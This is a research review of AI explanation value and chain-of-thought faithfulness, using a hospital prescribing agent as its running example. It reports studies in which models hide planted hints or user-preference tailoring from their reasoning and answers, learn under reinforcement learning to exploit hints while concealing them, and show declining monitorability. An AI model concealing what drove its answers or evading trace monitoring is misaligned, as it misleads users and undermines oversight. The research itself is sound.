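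For a doctor who is about to reject the advice, this is the switching formula with A = 1 and B = 0, because a perfect check makes her switch whenever the advice is right and never when it is wrong. The link to the old culture report is close to a perfect check on the claim about resistance. Because checking takes less effort with the link, it is worthwhile over a wider range of odds. The link therefore helps both a doctor who distrusts the agent and one who would otherwise follow it blindly.

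Kuhle is mainly concerned that AI has made text easy to write while readers' attention has stayed limited. If an agent attaches a note to every order and the doctor has time to check ten notes a day, doubling the number of notes means she has to ignore a larger share or trust them without checking. The model assumes that readers know the odds for each author, which for the doctor would mean knowing how often the agent is right about patients like this one.

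### Why an ideal reasoner would not need the explanation

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves a specified decision. To apply their method, a researcher must state the available actions, the uncertain facts, and a score for every combination of action and fact. The researcher can then calculate how well an ideal reasoner would do. She knows how often each pattern of evidence occurs with each outcome, updates her probabilities correctly and always takes the action with the best expected score.

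Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation computed from information she already has. Suppose she has read the patient's whole record and the agent's recommendation. The program that writes the explanation uses only the record and the recommendation, so she could work out what the explanation will contain before she opens it. Reading it can't change her probabilities, and she chooses the same drug. In their notation,

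R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

where R is the best average score attainable with the information in brackets, X is the record, Ŷ is the recommendation and Z is the explanation. The proof relies on a theorem of the statistician David Blackwell. If one set of information is a processed version of another, it can never support better decisions. Here each side of the equation is a processed version of the other, so they have equal value. By the same argument, if the record contains everything the agent used, the recommendation tells her nothing new either.

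The result applies to faithful and unfaithful explanations alike. It doesn't apply if the agent has telephoned the laboratory and the explanation contains a result that is missing from the record. Otherwise, anyone who expects an explanation to help must believe that its readers don't already make full use of the information they have. Guo and colleagues measure how much room this leaves for improvement with three values:

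- The theoretic value is the difference between an ideal reasoner's score with all the information about each case and her score with only the overall odds.
- The human-complementary value is the difference between her score with all that information and her score when she sees only the decision a person made unaided. It shows how much useful information people have failed to use.
- The behavioural value is the change in real people's average score when they receive the explanation, which researchers measure in a randomised experiment.

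The theoretic value doesn't depend on the explanation. If it is close to zero, even a perfect reading of each case would hardly improve decisions, so no explanation is likely to help much. Guo and colleagues illustrate this with the decision whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, an unnecessary biopsy scores 0, and no biopsy scores 0.5. Using chest X-rays and blood tests from hospital records, they estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score attainable from the overall odds alone. The "human" decisions came from a rule applied to radiology reports, so the example shows how the method works but doesn't measure doctors' skill.

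Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of two earlier experiments does use human decisions. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Their unaided decisions contained little useful information, and three kinds of explanation raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. The 7-point gain came from highlighting random words, a real example of an explanation that helped people without being faithful. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost nothing useful beyond what people's own decisions reflected, and accuracy changed by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiment.

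Guo and colleagues dispute Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to be verifiable to improve decisions. For example, a notice that the agent is often wrong about pneumonia would not help the doctor verify its advice about a particular patient, but it might lead her to rely more on what she saw and heard at the bedside.

### Readers with limited time or skill

An explanation can still help a reader who falls short of the ideal, and Guo and colleagues describe two such readers. One has an imprecise picture of the evidence, like a doctor who has skimmed the record. Highlighted entries may help her find the facts that matter with less effort. The other has the right probabilities but doesn't reliably choose the best action, perhaps because she is at the end of a night shift. She can use the explanation to estimate how likely the recommendation is to be right and give it more or less weight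 accordingly. For instance, she can check whether she would have considered the highlighted entries important.

This second strategy works only if sensible-looking highlights tend to accompany correct advice. It would fail with an agent trained to highlight whatever doctors find sensible. A person who knew nothing about infections or the agent's past accuracy could not estimate how likely the advice was to be right. She could benefit from the explanation only if it included that probability.

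Readers also differ in what they infer from an agent's choice of highlights. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) models a person who has time to look at only a few facts, chosen by an algorithm. A "sophisticated" reader knows how the algorithm selects facts and learns from the selection as well as from the facts, while a "naive" reader takes the highlighted facts at face value.

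In a medical version of one of their examples, two test results are each positive or negative with equal probability, and the agent can highlight only one. It highlights the first result if the two agree and the second if they differ. A doctor who knows this rule can work out both results from the highlight, while one who doesn't know it learns only the highlighted result and has to guess the other. Guo and Spiess show that a rule designed for sophisticated readers can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones. The best rule for sophisticated readers is also very hard to compute, even when the agent may highlight only one yes-or-no fact. They recommend designing for naive readers, for whom the best rule is manageable to compute when the number of highlights is small. Under any given rule, sophisticated readers do at least as well as naive ones.

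Guo and Spiess then used data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul to simulate readers. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut the readers' error by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. More information can hurt a naive reader because she may draw the wrong conclusion from a true but atypical detail. The algorithm tests how each fact would change the reader's error, so it can leave out the misleading ones.

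To do this, the algorithm has to know the right answer better than the reader does. A hospital agent that was wrong about the infection could use the same method to lead the doctor to the same wrong conclusion while showing only true facts. The highlights may also be unfaithful, since the algorithm chooses them for their effect on the reader, whether or not they affected any recommendation. Guo and Spiess assume that the designer and the reader want the same result, and mention conflicting aims only as an extension.

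*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) studies how to train prediction tools when using them takes attention. In its model, a person can either ignore the tool or take in its whole output, and her effort is proportional to the amount of information she absorbs. She should use the tool only if the improvement in her decision, per unit of information, outweighs the effort of absorbing that unit. The same calculation can compare a long explanation with a short one.

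Suppose the doctor thinks two drugs are equally likely to be right, and the right choice is worth 100. She would choose correctly 90% of the time after a long explanation and 80% after a short one. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Explanation | Right choices | Information absorbed | Gain over guessing, per bit |
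|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 90% | 0.53 bits | 75 |
| Short | 80% | 0.28 bits | 108 |

If each bit of information takes the doctor less than about 40 units of effort to absorb, the long explanation is better, even after subtracting that effort. Above that level, the short one is better. Above 75 she would ignore the long explanation, and above 108 she would ignore both. A busy doctor may therefore make better decisions with the less informative explanation because she will use it.

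In Gans's model, the short explanation can be better only because the doctor can't shorten the long one herself. If she could skim the long one without effort and stop at the useful part, it would never be worse. Gans suggests that designers may be able to keep the fuller prediction and present it through a simpler display, such as a few categories of risk.

### When advice discourages further investigation

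In the models so far, the doctor decides using only the information she already has. In practice she can also order a test or search the record, and advice may affect whether she does. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models this sequence. The doctor starts with a probability for each possible condition and updates these after receiving the AI's advice. She then chooses how much more information to gather, at a cost that grows with the uncertainty it removes, before she acts.

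The person making the decision knows how reliable the advice is and makes no reasoning errors. She maximises the value of the final action minus the effort she spends investigating. Chen and colleagues judge the result by the value of the action alone, because the effort often falls only on her and others can't easily observe it.

In the paper's example, patients have one of three conditions. Treatment helps a little if the illness is mild, helps a lot if it is severe, and does harm if the patient has a condition that makes treatment unsafe. The agent identifies severe cases perfectly but doesn't distinguish between the other two conditions. The table converts the paper's probabilities into numbers per 1,000 patients.

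| Condition | Patients | Value of treating one | Treated without the agent | Treated with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 300 | 1 | 133 | 0 |
| Unsafe to treat | 600 | −3 | 9 | 0 |
| Severe illness | 100 | 3 | 86 | 100 |
| Total value of treatment | | | 364 | 300 |

Without the agent, the doctor investigates because she might find a severe case, and she also finds many mild ones. With the agent, she treats the severe cases at once. Of the remaining 900 patients, one in three would benefit slightly from treatment and two in three would be harmed by it. Finding the mild cases is no longer worth the effort, so she stops investigating these patients and treats none of them. The total value of treatment falls by 17.6%.

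The doctor has done well by her own standard, because she has avoided 244 units of investigation costs and lost only 64 units of treatment value, but the patients bear that loss. A better explanation wouldn't solve this problem, since she already knows that a third of the remaining patients have a mild illness. The hospital would have to make the follow-up test cheaper or require her to order it.

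Such harm can't occur when there are only two possible conditions, whatever the available actions and their values. Advice can then only make one condition more likely and the other less likely, whereas with three or more it can settle one question and leave the doctor unwilling to investigate another. In an example with four categories of patient, advice draws some of her attention to a common, low-stakes category and away from three serious ones, which causes a loss of less than 1%.

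Chen and colleagues then let the doctor choose how carefully to interpret the advice, which takes further effort. They prove that making interpretation easier can make decisions worse. They start from a case like the treatment example, in which fully interpreting the advice leads to worse decisions. Then they make interpretation harder, until investigating the patient directly takes less effort. The doctor now ignores the advice, investigates as much as she would have without it, and makes better decisions.

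In a numerical example with three conditions and three actions, the best possible score is 4. When interpreting the advice takes no effort, the doctor takes in all of it, investigates less and scores 3.467 on average. When interpreting it takes so much effort that she ignores it, she scores 3.712. The lowest reported score, 3.452, occurs between these extremes, where she learns less from the advice but it still discourages her from investigating.

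The proof shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. It also concerns the effort of understanding advice in general, rather than the effect of any particular kind of explanation. In the hospital, a one-sentence explanation that saves the doctor two minutes of reading could still lead her to skip the morning urine culture. The switching formula does not count this loss, because it compares reading with rejecting the advice and leaves out the option of ordering another test. Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone evaluating such a system record follow-up tests, searches and checks as well as final decisions.

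### How much the agent should say to an unfamiliar user

An agent could save the doctor time by explaining only what she needs to know, but it may not know what she already knows. Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, studied this problem with a simulated rescue robot and a human supervisor. They extended the method in which an agent corrects a person's beliefs where they differ from its own model. They assumed that supervisors fall into a few types, each with its own false beliefs. For example, one type thinks refuelling is unnecessary, and another is surprised when the robot picks up a first-aid kit.

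The robot presents its plan step by step and pays for both talking and puzzling the supervisor. At each stage the cost is

λ × (cost of the messages sent) + (cost of all the steps that still puzzle the supervisor)

A high λ makes the robot say less. An unexplained step adds to the penalty again at every later stage until it stops being puzzling, so an early explanation can reduce the total more than a late one.

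Suppose, using invented numbers for the hospital example, that a message carries a penalty of 1 and a puzzling step carries a penalty of 3 per stage. The agent thinks there is a probability q that the doctor will not understand why it wants a new culture in the morning. If the exchange lasts one stage, silence has an average penalty of 3q, so the agent should explain when q is above one third. If she would stay puzzled for three stages, the average penalty is 9q, so the agent should explain when q is above one ninth.

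The robot can also learn from the supervisor's reactions. If a step would puzzle a newcomer but not an expert, the robot can stay silent and see whether the supervisor objects. An objection adds to the cost, but it reveals the supervisor's type and makes later explanations shorter. Finding the best such plan takes too much computation, so Soni and colleagues used approximations. In simulated rescue tasks with λ set to 1, a robot that knew the supervisor's type from the start had an average cost of 1.73. Their main method, which had to infer the type, added 0.93 to that cost, while a robot that treated all supervisors alike added 12.06.

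They also tested personalised explanations on 40 people, each working from the beliefs of one type of supervisor. Half received explanations that adapted to their reactions, and half received explanations designed to satisfy every type at once. The personalised group finished in 101 seconds on average, against 120 for the others, and were left with fewer steps they found unexpected (0.65 against 1.45). They also scored higher on a four-point quiz about the task (3.45 against 2.6). The groups were small, but all three differences were statistically significant.

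The model assumes that each person fits one of the known types, believes every message and reports honestly when a step seems unexpected. It also treats the robot's own model of the task as correct, so any doubts that an explanation removes from the supervisor's mind are mistaken. The doctor's doubts, however, may be justified, and an agent that followed this cost formula would try to remove them even when it had recommended the wrong drug. It would also count a high A and a high B equally as successes.

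## Tests of AI systems: do their explanations match their behaviour?

A hospital can run its agent on thousands of altered records and compare the entries that change its advice with the entries its explanations mention. Most tests of faithfulness work this way. A program or another language model usually scores the explanations, so researchers can test far more cases than human readers could score. These tests measure how well explanations match behaviour, but not whether doctors would make better decisions with them.

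### Hint tests

The best-known test plants a reason and checks whether the model discloses it.

1. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records its answer.
2. The researcher asks again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B.
3. The researcher keeps only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer, because there the hint probably caused the switch.
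4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts the early results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that planted cues could sway a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning trace mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek R1. Traces that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not necessarily complete.

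Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions from academic tests. The models acknowledged hints at rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency with earlier answers (35.5%). Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a small difference between two models means little.

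Most users never read the trace, and the answer they read discloses much less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the traces and the visible answers separately for words related to the hint. The table covers 10,506 cases in which a model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
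| Trace omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best rate in *Lie to Me*, mentioned the hint only in its trace in 92.5% of cases. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers contained a word connected with the hint. Qwen3.5-27B was much more open, with a trace-only rate of 19.6%. Disclosure also depended on the kind of hint. When models followed a professor's opinion, they mentioned it in both the trace and the answer 58.8% of the time, but when they used leaked or unauthorised information, they usually mentioned it only in the trace. A doctor who reads only the agent's closing paragraph could therefore miss an influence that the trace records.

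Searching for words misses paraphrases, and words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for unrelated reasons. Young also counted every wrong answer that matched the hint, including any that the model would have given without it. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses a stricter test. It plants wrong hints in open-ended questions that the model first answered correctly, so the model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. The judge then has to find that the trace acknowledges the hint's influence on the answer.

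In all these tests the hint is part of the prompt, but an agent finds much of its information by searching and opening files. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this difference matters. They asked 15 open-weight models about disputed issues, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the leaning. Among the answers that sided with the user, Gema and colleagues counted how many reasoning traces stated a decision to tailor the answer.

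All 15 models stated this less often when the evidence came through a tool, and less often when they had to infer the leaning. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points to 77. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it. To measure how often tailoring goes unrecorded, Gema and colleagues multiply two shares:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × share of those whose traces don't say so

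If half of all answers followed the preference and 70% of those answers had no mention of it in their traces, 35% of all answers would be tailored without any record. Some answers may have matched the user's leaning for other reasons, although Gema and colleagues counted a case only if the same model took no firm position without the evidence. They also wrote the tool calls, so the test doesn't cover what a model looks up on its own. The result still matters for the hospital, because an agent that opens the doctor's emails and finds that she likes early discharges could shape its advice to suit her and leave no record of it.

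A hint test can show that a model omitted something that changed its answer. But it covers only the influences that researchers think to plant, and most of those are improper, so the results may not carry over to good reasons. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If medical agents behaved similarly, they would seldom mention the fact that led them to the right drug.

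### Ordinary questions without hints

A planted hint is an odd thing to find in a question, and a model might explain itself better when nobody is trying to mislead it. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They asked 15 models the same comparison in both directions, for example whether one film came out later than another and then the reverse. One answer has to be yes and the other no. They used 4,834 such pairs and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

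- The model was right at least 50 percentage points more often on one question than on the other.
- On that whole group of questions, such as all those about film dates, the model leaned towards yes or towards no by at least five percentage points.
- The question that it got wrong more often was the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

One pair of questions was about the Ajay River in India and a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. In the example Arcuschin and colleagues print, it reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, and in the printed example it reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Either argument looks acceptable alone, and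 only comparing them shows that the model applied whichever standard led to no. In other pairs, models changed the facts, giving the same film different release dates in the two answers.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, at 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a low limit on reasoning length had the lowest, at 0.04%, or two pairs. Raising the limit increased its rate slightly, because it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

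Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models leaned towards an answer first and then built an argument for it. They acknowledge that rewording a question might instead lead a model to recall different facts and so reach a different answer. But they found that the models' internal states partly encoded the leaning before the reasoning began, which is evidence against this alternative.

The test detects inconsistency, so it can't detect a bias that a model applies consistently. An agent that always favoured one company's antibiotic and never mentioned this preference would pass.

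### Prediction tests

Hint tests and reversed questions look for failures. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures simulatability instead. Its researchers tested 18 models in five steps.

1. A model reads a short description of, say, a patient with chest pain, decides whether he has heart disease and explains the decision.
2. The researchers take another patient from the same dataset who differs in no more than two features.
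3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first patient and the decision, and predicts what the first model will decide about the other patient.
4. The predictor also makes a prediction with the explanation in view.
5. The first model decides about the other patient, and the researchers check both predictions.

They used 7,000 such pairs on subjects including diabetes, breast cancer, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results of five predictors. Explanations from all 18 models improved the predictions, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since a predictor that is already accurate has little room to improve, the researchers also divide each gain by the largest gain possible:

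normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a predictor correctly predicts the hospital agent's advice for 70 of 100 similar patients without the explanation and for 79 with it. It gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the normalised gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. An improvement from 90 to 93 would also score 30%, because it removes the same share of the errors. A score of 100% would mean that explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative score that they made it worse. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

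The researchers tested whether explanations help a predictor only by adding medical knowledge or also by revealing something about the model that wrote them. They compared each model's explanations with ones written by other models that had reached the same decision. The model's own explanations helped more, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers conclude that a model has some information about its own decision-making that an outside model lacks.

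Some explanations misled the predictors. All five made the wrong prediction for 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, and for 6% to 8% of those from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it avoids taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

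These were all choices between two options, based on a few listed features. A hospital record is far longer, and a doctor may not draw the same inferences from an explanation as a language model does.

### Why hint tests and prediction tests seem to disagree

An explanation can omit something that affected the agent's advice and still contain useful information, so it can seem unfaithful in a hint test but fairly informative in a prediction test. Suppose the hospital agent weighs the old culture, the man's kidney function and the ward that admitted him, but its explanation mentions only the first two. These two facts help a predictor get 79 patients right instead of 70. A researcher who changed only the ward would find that the advice changed but the explanation didn't mention the ward, so the agent would score zero on the hint test.

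The tests' percentages also have different denominators. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted the hint in 75% of the cases in which the hint had changed its answer. In Arcuschin and colleagues' test, it gave contradictory justifications for 0.04% of all pairs, including the many it answered correctly.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* argues that hint tests and tests for contradictions will stop working as models improve, because better models are misled by fewer hints and make fewer errors. The researchers note that Anthropic said in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated test of faithful reasoning. The argument is stronger for exam questions than for matters of opinion, because when a user's preference sways a model's judgement on a disputed question, the model has not made an error that greater ability would remove.

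The hospital should choose a test based on what it wants to know. If doctors want to anticipate the agent's advice for their next patients, the prediction score is more relevant. If the hospital worries that the agent favours a sponsor's drug, an average improvement in prediction does little to rule that out, so it should add the sponsor's name to some records and check whether the agent's response changes.

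### Do the written steps do any work?

A reasoning trace comes before the answer but may not have produced it. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether it did by cutting traces short after each sentence and asking the model for its answer at that point. If the answer stops changing after a certain sentence, it was probably determined before the model wrote the rest.

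Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step more finely. They stopped a trace just before a step, let the model finish from there 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same from just after the step. They defined the step's importance as the difference between the two rates, and called a step consequential if they were confident it changed the rate by more than 10 percentage points.

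In one geometry problem, the model wrote at step 220 that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and at step 305 that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Although the two remarks look similar, the first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94% by uncovering a wrong sign.

Consequential steps were rare, at about 2% of all steps for the smallest model, and other language models could not reliably identify them by reading the traces. The best untrained judge scored one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task reached roughly half of that maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% of it on traces that ended in a right one. A doctor who reads in a trace that the old culture "settles the matter" therefore has little reason to think that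 this sentence affected the answer.

Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test, using 100 personal disputes in which most people thought the author was in the wrong. The model sided with the author 37% of the time without a hint, and 95% of the time with a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the hint to 15% with it. The hint had usually determined the answer before the model wrote anything, so even a trace that openly mentioned the hint might have played no part in reaching the answer.

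A step can score zero and still be necessary. If a model always works out the same intermediate result, stopping it just before that result does not change the expected outcome, because the model will write the result again. Du and colleagues measured only how much a step changed the expected outcome, not whether the answer depended on it. They worked mainly with mathematics problems and with models of at most 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

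Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether models would follow errors inserted into their reasoning traces. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they altered one step of the reasoning, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not controlled the result. The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer.

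| Model | School mathematics | Academic knowledge | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma answered 86.5% of the school mathematics questions and 57.9% of the hard reasoning questions correctly. Its answers mostly did not depend on its written steps on easy tasks, but often followed them on hard ones. The DeepSeek model had learned to check its work during training, which probably explains why its answers followed fewer of the errors in its written steps.

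The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Jia and Mu altered numbers in the mathematics problems and inserted false statements in the others. But when they altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, Gemma's rate rose from 3.9% to 64.5%, so the kind of alteration can't explain the pattern. Their automatic scoring exaggerated the size of the effect. In a random sample of hard reasoning cases, human annotators found that the error had carried through in 24%, compared with the scoring program's 44%. The annotators' figures for knowledge and mathematics were 15% and 0%, so the three categories stayed in the same order.

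For a routine infection, then, the agent's trace may have no effect on its advice, although it could still accurately describe how the agent reached that advice. In a difficult case, the trace is more likely to determine the recommendation, so an early mistake in it is more likely to result in the doctor getting wrong advice. Which cases are difficult depends on the model. As models improve, they can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning.

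*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes signs that this is happening in the newest systems. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that traces from GPT-6 Astra were substantially less useful for monitoring than those of earlier models, and that the model could do many more tasks with no trace. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remained readable and informative. Davies and Bearman propose five indicators that developers should publish, including scores on a range of faithfulness tests. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish some of the five, but none publishes them all. Developers also rely mostly on private tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

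### Training models to explain faithfully

People can't write correct explanations for a model to learn from, because the correct explanation depends on how that particular model decides. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, approximated correct explanations instead. They had a model classify short texts, such as social media posts, as positive or negative, then blanked out each word in turn to find the one whose removal most reduced the model's confidence. They treated that word as the "correct" explanation and trained the model on 50,000 such examples.

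To test the result, they asked the model which word mattered most, removed that word and checked whether the classification changed. For the larger of their two models, it changed 14.0% of the time before training and 25.5% afterwards. Training the same model on correct classifications without explanations left the score at 14.1%. The scores look low partly because removing a single word often can't change the classification. Even the constructed explanations passed only about 30% of the time.

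The improvement carried over to some new situations. A model trained to name important words also became better at rewriting a sentence to change its own classification, without being trained to do so. The improvement was smaller on new classification tasks, at 7.2 percentage points on one and 4.4 on another. Models trained on the other two forms of explanation, blanking out a word or rewriting the sentence, did poorly on new tasks. Doi and colleagues used models from the Llama 2 generation and mostly one-word explanations, which are far simpler than an account of why a patient needs ceftriaxone.

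*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many outputs and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Explanations earn a reward if they are faithful, which the paper defines as mentioning an inserted text if and only if it changed the model's decision. In the paper's example, someone stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that he did so to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is inserted into the question, the model answers that he wanted to take the credit, so a faithful explanation has to mention that word.

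Before training, what the two models mentioned barely correlated with what influenced them. After training with random words, the correlation was 0.536 for Llama 3.1-8B and 0.404 for Qwen3-8B, where 1 would be perfect. With insertions such as a remark that a teacher believes the answer is A, the reported correlations were 0.664 and 0.607, and the best result on unfamiliar datasets was 0.691. These last three figures need confirmation, because the paper also gives them for a separate task in which models only predicted whether an insertion had changed their answer.

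Models that had learned to recognise influential insertions in that separate task still failed to mention them when they explained their answers, and often wrote that the inserted word had not affected the decision. A hospital therefore could not assume that an agent would disclose its reasons just because it could identify them.

Training generalised to new questions much better than to new kinds of influence. When Llama had trained on random words and was tested with remarks about a teacher's opinion, the correlation was only 0.178. Qwen showed no transfer from random words to remarks, and neither model showed any from remarks to random words. An agent trained to disclose the effect of stray words might therefore still fail to disclose the effect of the admitting ward. The researchers also labelled which insertions were influential before training and did not update the labels as the model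 changed, so some of the improvement may have come from the model's decisions shifting to fit the old labels. Explanations also became shorter, especially when the model detected no influence, and the researchers did not measure whether readers would find them adequate.

Other training can make explanations less faithful. Young reports that models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a reward mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of their traces. Davies and Bearman warn that penalising particular content in a trace can teach a model to leave that content out without changing its behaviour.

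### Agents that take actions

Most of these tests concern single answers. An agent must also choose when to act, and one action can depend on many earlier ones. *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) evaluated several ways of explaining agents trained by reinforcement learning. Tests without human readers revealed problems with the faithfulness of causal explanations, which present an action as the effect of particular causes. In a separate test with people, how useful an explanation was depended on whether they had to predict the agent's behaviour or understand it.

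*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) adapts the prediction test to an agent that plays Crafter, a survival game that requires long-term planning. A language model reads an explanation of the agent's behaviour and predicts what the agent will do in an unseen situation. A good explanation should reveal this agent's particular preferences, since anyone who knows the game could guess what a sensible player would do. The method checks draft explanations by changing the game situation and rerunning the agent.

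Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a more practical test in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*. They plan to introduce a fault into an agent, give a coding model an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and measure how well the agent performs after the coding model tries to repair it. They have not yet published results. The test would be more useful for engineers who maintain an agent than for doctors who consult one.

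An agent may also decide to do nothing. A hospital agent that watches prescriptions has to choose when to interrupt, and if it wrongly stays silent, the doctor never sees an explanation to question. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) studied this choice in written group conversations. At each point the agent could speak, for example to correct a wrong deadline, or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice about 13% of the time. The study used Qwen3-8B because that model can either decide directly or write out its reasoning first.

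The table shows results on 400 decision points. The overall score, macro-F1, weights speaking and staying silent equally, and perfect decisions would score 1.

| Version of the model | Writes reasoning | Overall score | Spoke when it should have stayed silent | Stayed silent when it should have spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Original | Yes | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
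| Trained to decide directly | No | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Trained to decide directly | Yes | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

The version that made the best decisions gave no reasoning to inspect. Among the versions that gave reasoning, the best one had learned nothing specific to the task and missed more than half of the moments when it should have spoken. The trained version made far worse decisions when it had to write out its reasoning. A larger Qwen model showed the same pattern, scoring 0.713 when trained to decide directly and 0.562 when it then had to reason.

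The comparison would be fairer if training had improved the reasoning version as well, and Mendi and Bent tried several ways to do this. They first trained the model on its own traces that had led to correct decisions, but these couldn't teach it about the cases it got wrong. Reinforcement learning didn't help much either. Their method compares eight attempts at the same decision and reinforces the better ones, so the model learns nothing when all eight make the same mistake. The resulting scores of 0.520 and 0.549 were within the normal variation between training runs. The trade-off may therefore reflect the limits of these training methods on one small model and one set of artificial conversations, rather than a general rule.

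The higher of those two scores came from a version with an extra reward for faithfulness. The model earned a 30% bonus for a correct decision if cutting its reasoning short would have led to a different one. The bonus did not make the decisions depend more on the reasoning. Mendi and Bent found a likely cause when they replaced part of a trace with meaningless filler of the same length. This changed even more decisions than cutting the trace short, because any disruption pushed the model back towards its habit of speaking almost every time. A model could therefore earn the bonus by depending on the presence of some text, regardless of its content. The same problem could affect any test that only cuts traces short.

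Keeping the first half of the real reasoning brought decisions closer to the original ones than filler did, so the content had a modest effect. Mendi and Bent also tried to predict the decision from the model's internal state, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their predictions scored 0.664 before the reasoning began, hardly better than the 0.631 from the conversation alone, and 0.976 after it ended. For the version trained to decide directly, they scored 0.997 before it had written anything. The reasoning version apparently reached its decision while writing, which is some evidence that its traces were more than justifications for a decision already made.

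Reinforcement learning raised the share of traces that named the right kind of reason for speaking, such as a factual error or a missing definition, from 37.8% to 47.4%. Mendi and Bent do not count this as an improvement in faithfulness, because a model can name the right reason for speaking without having spoken for that reason.

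## Experiments with people who had already chosen differently from the AI

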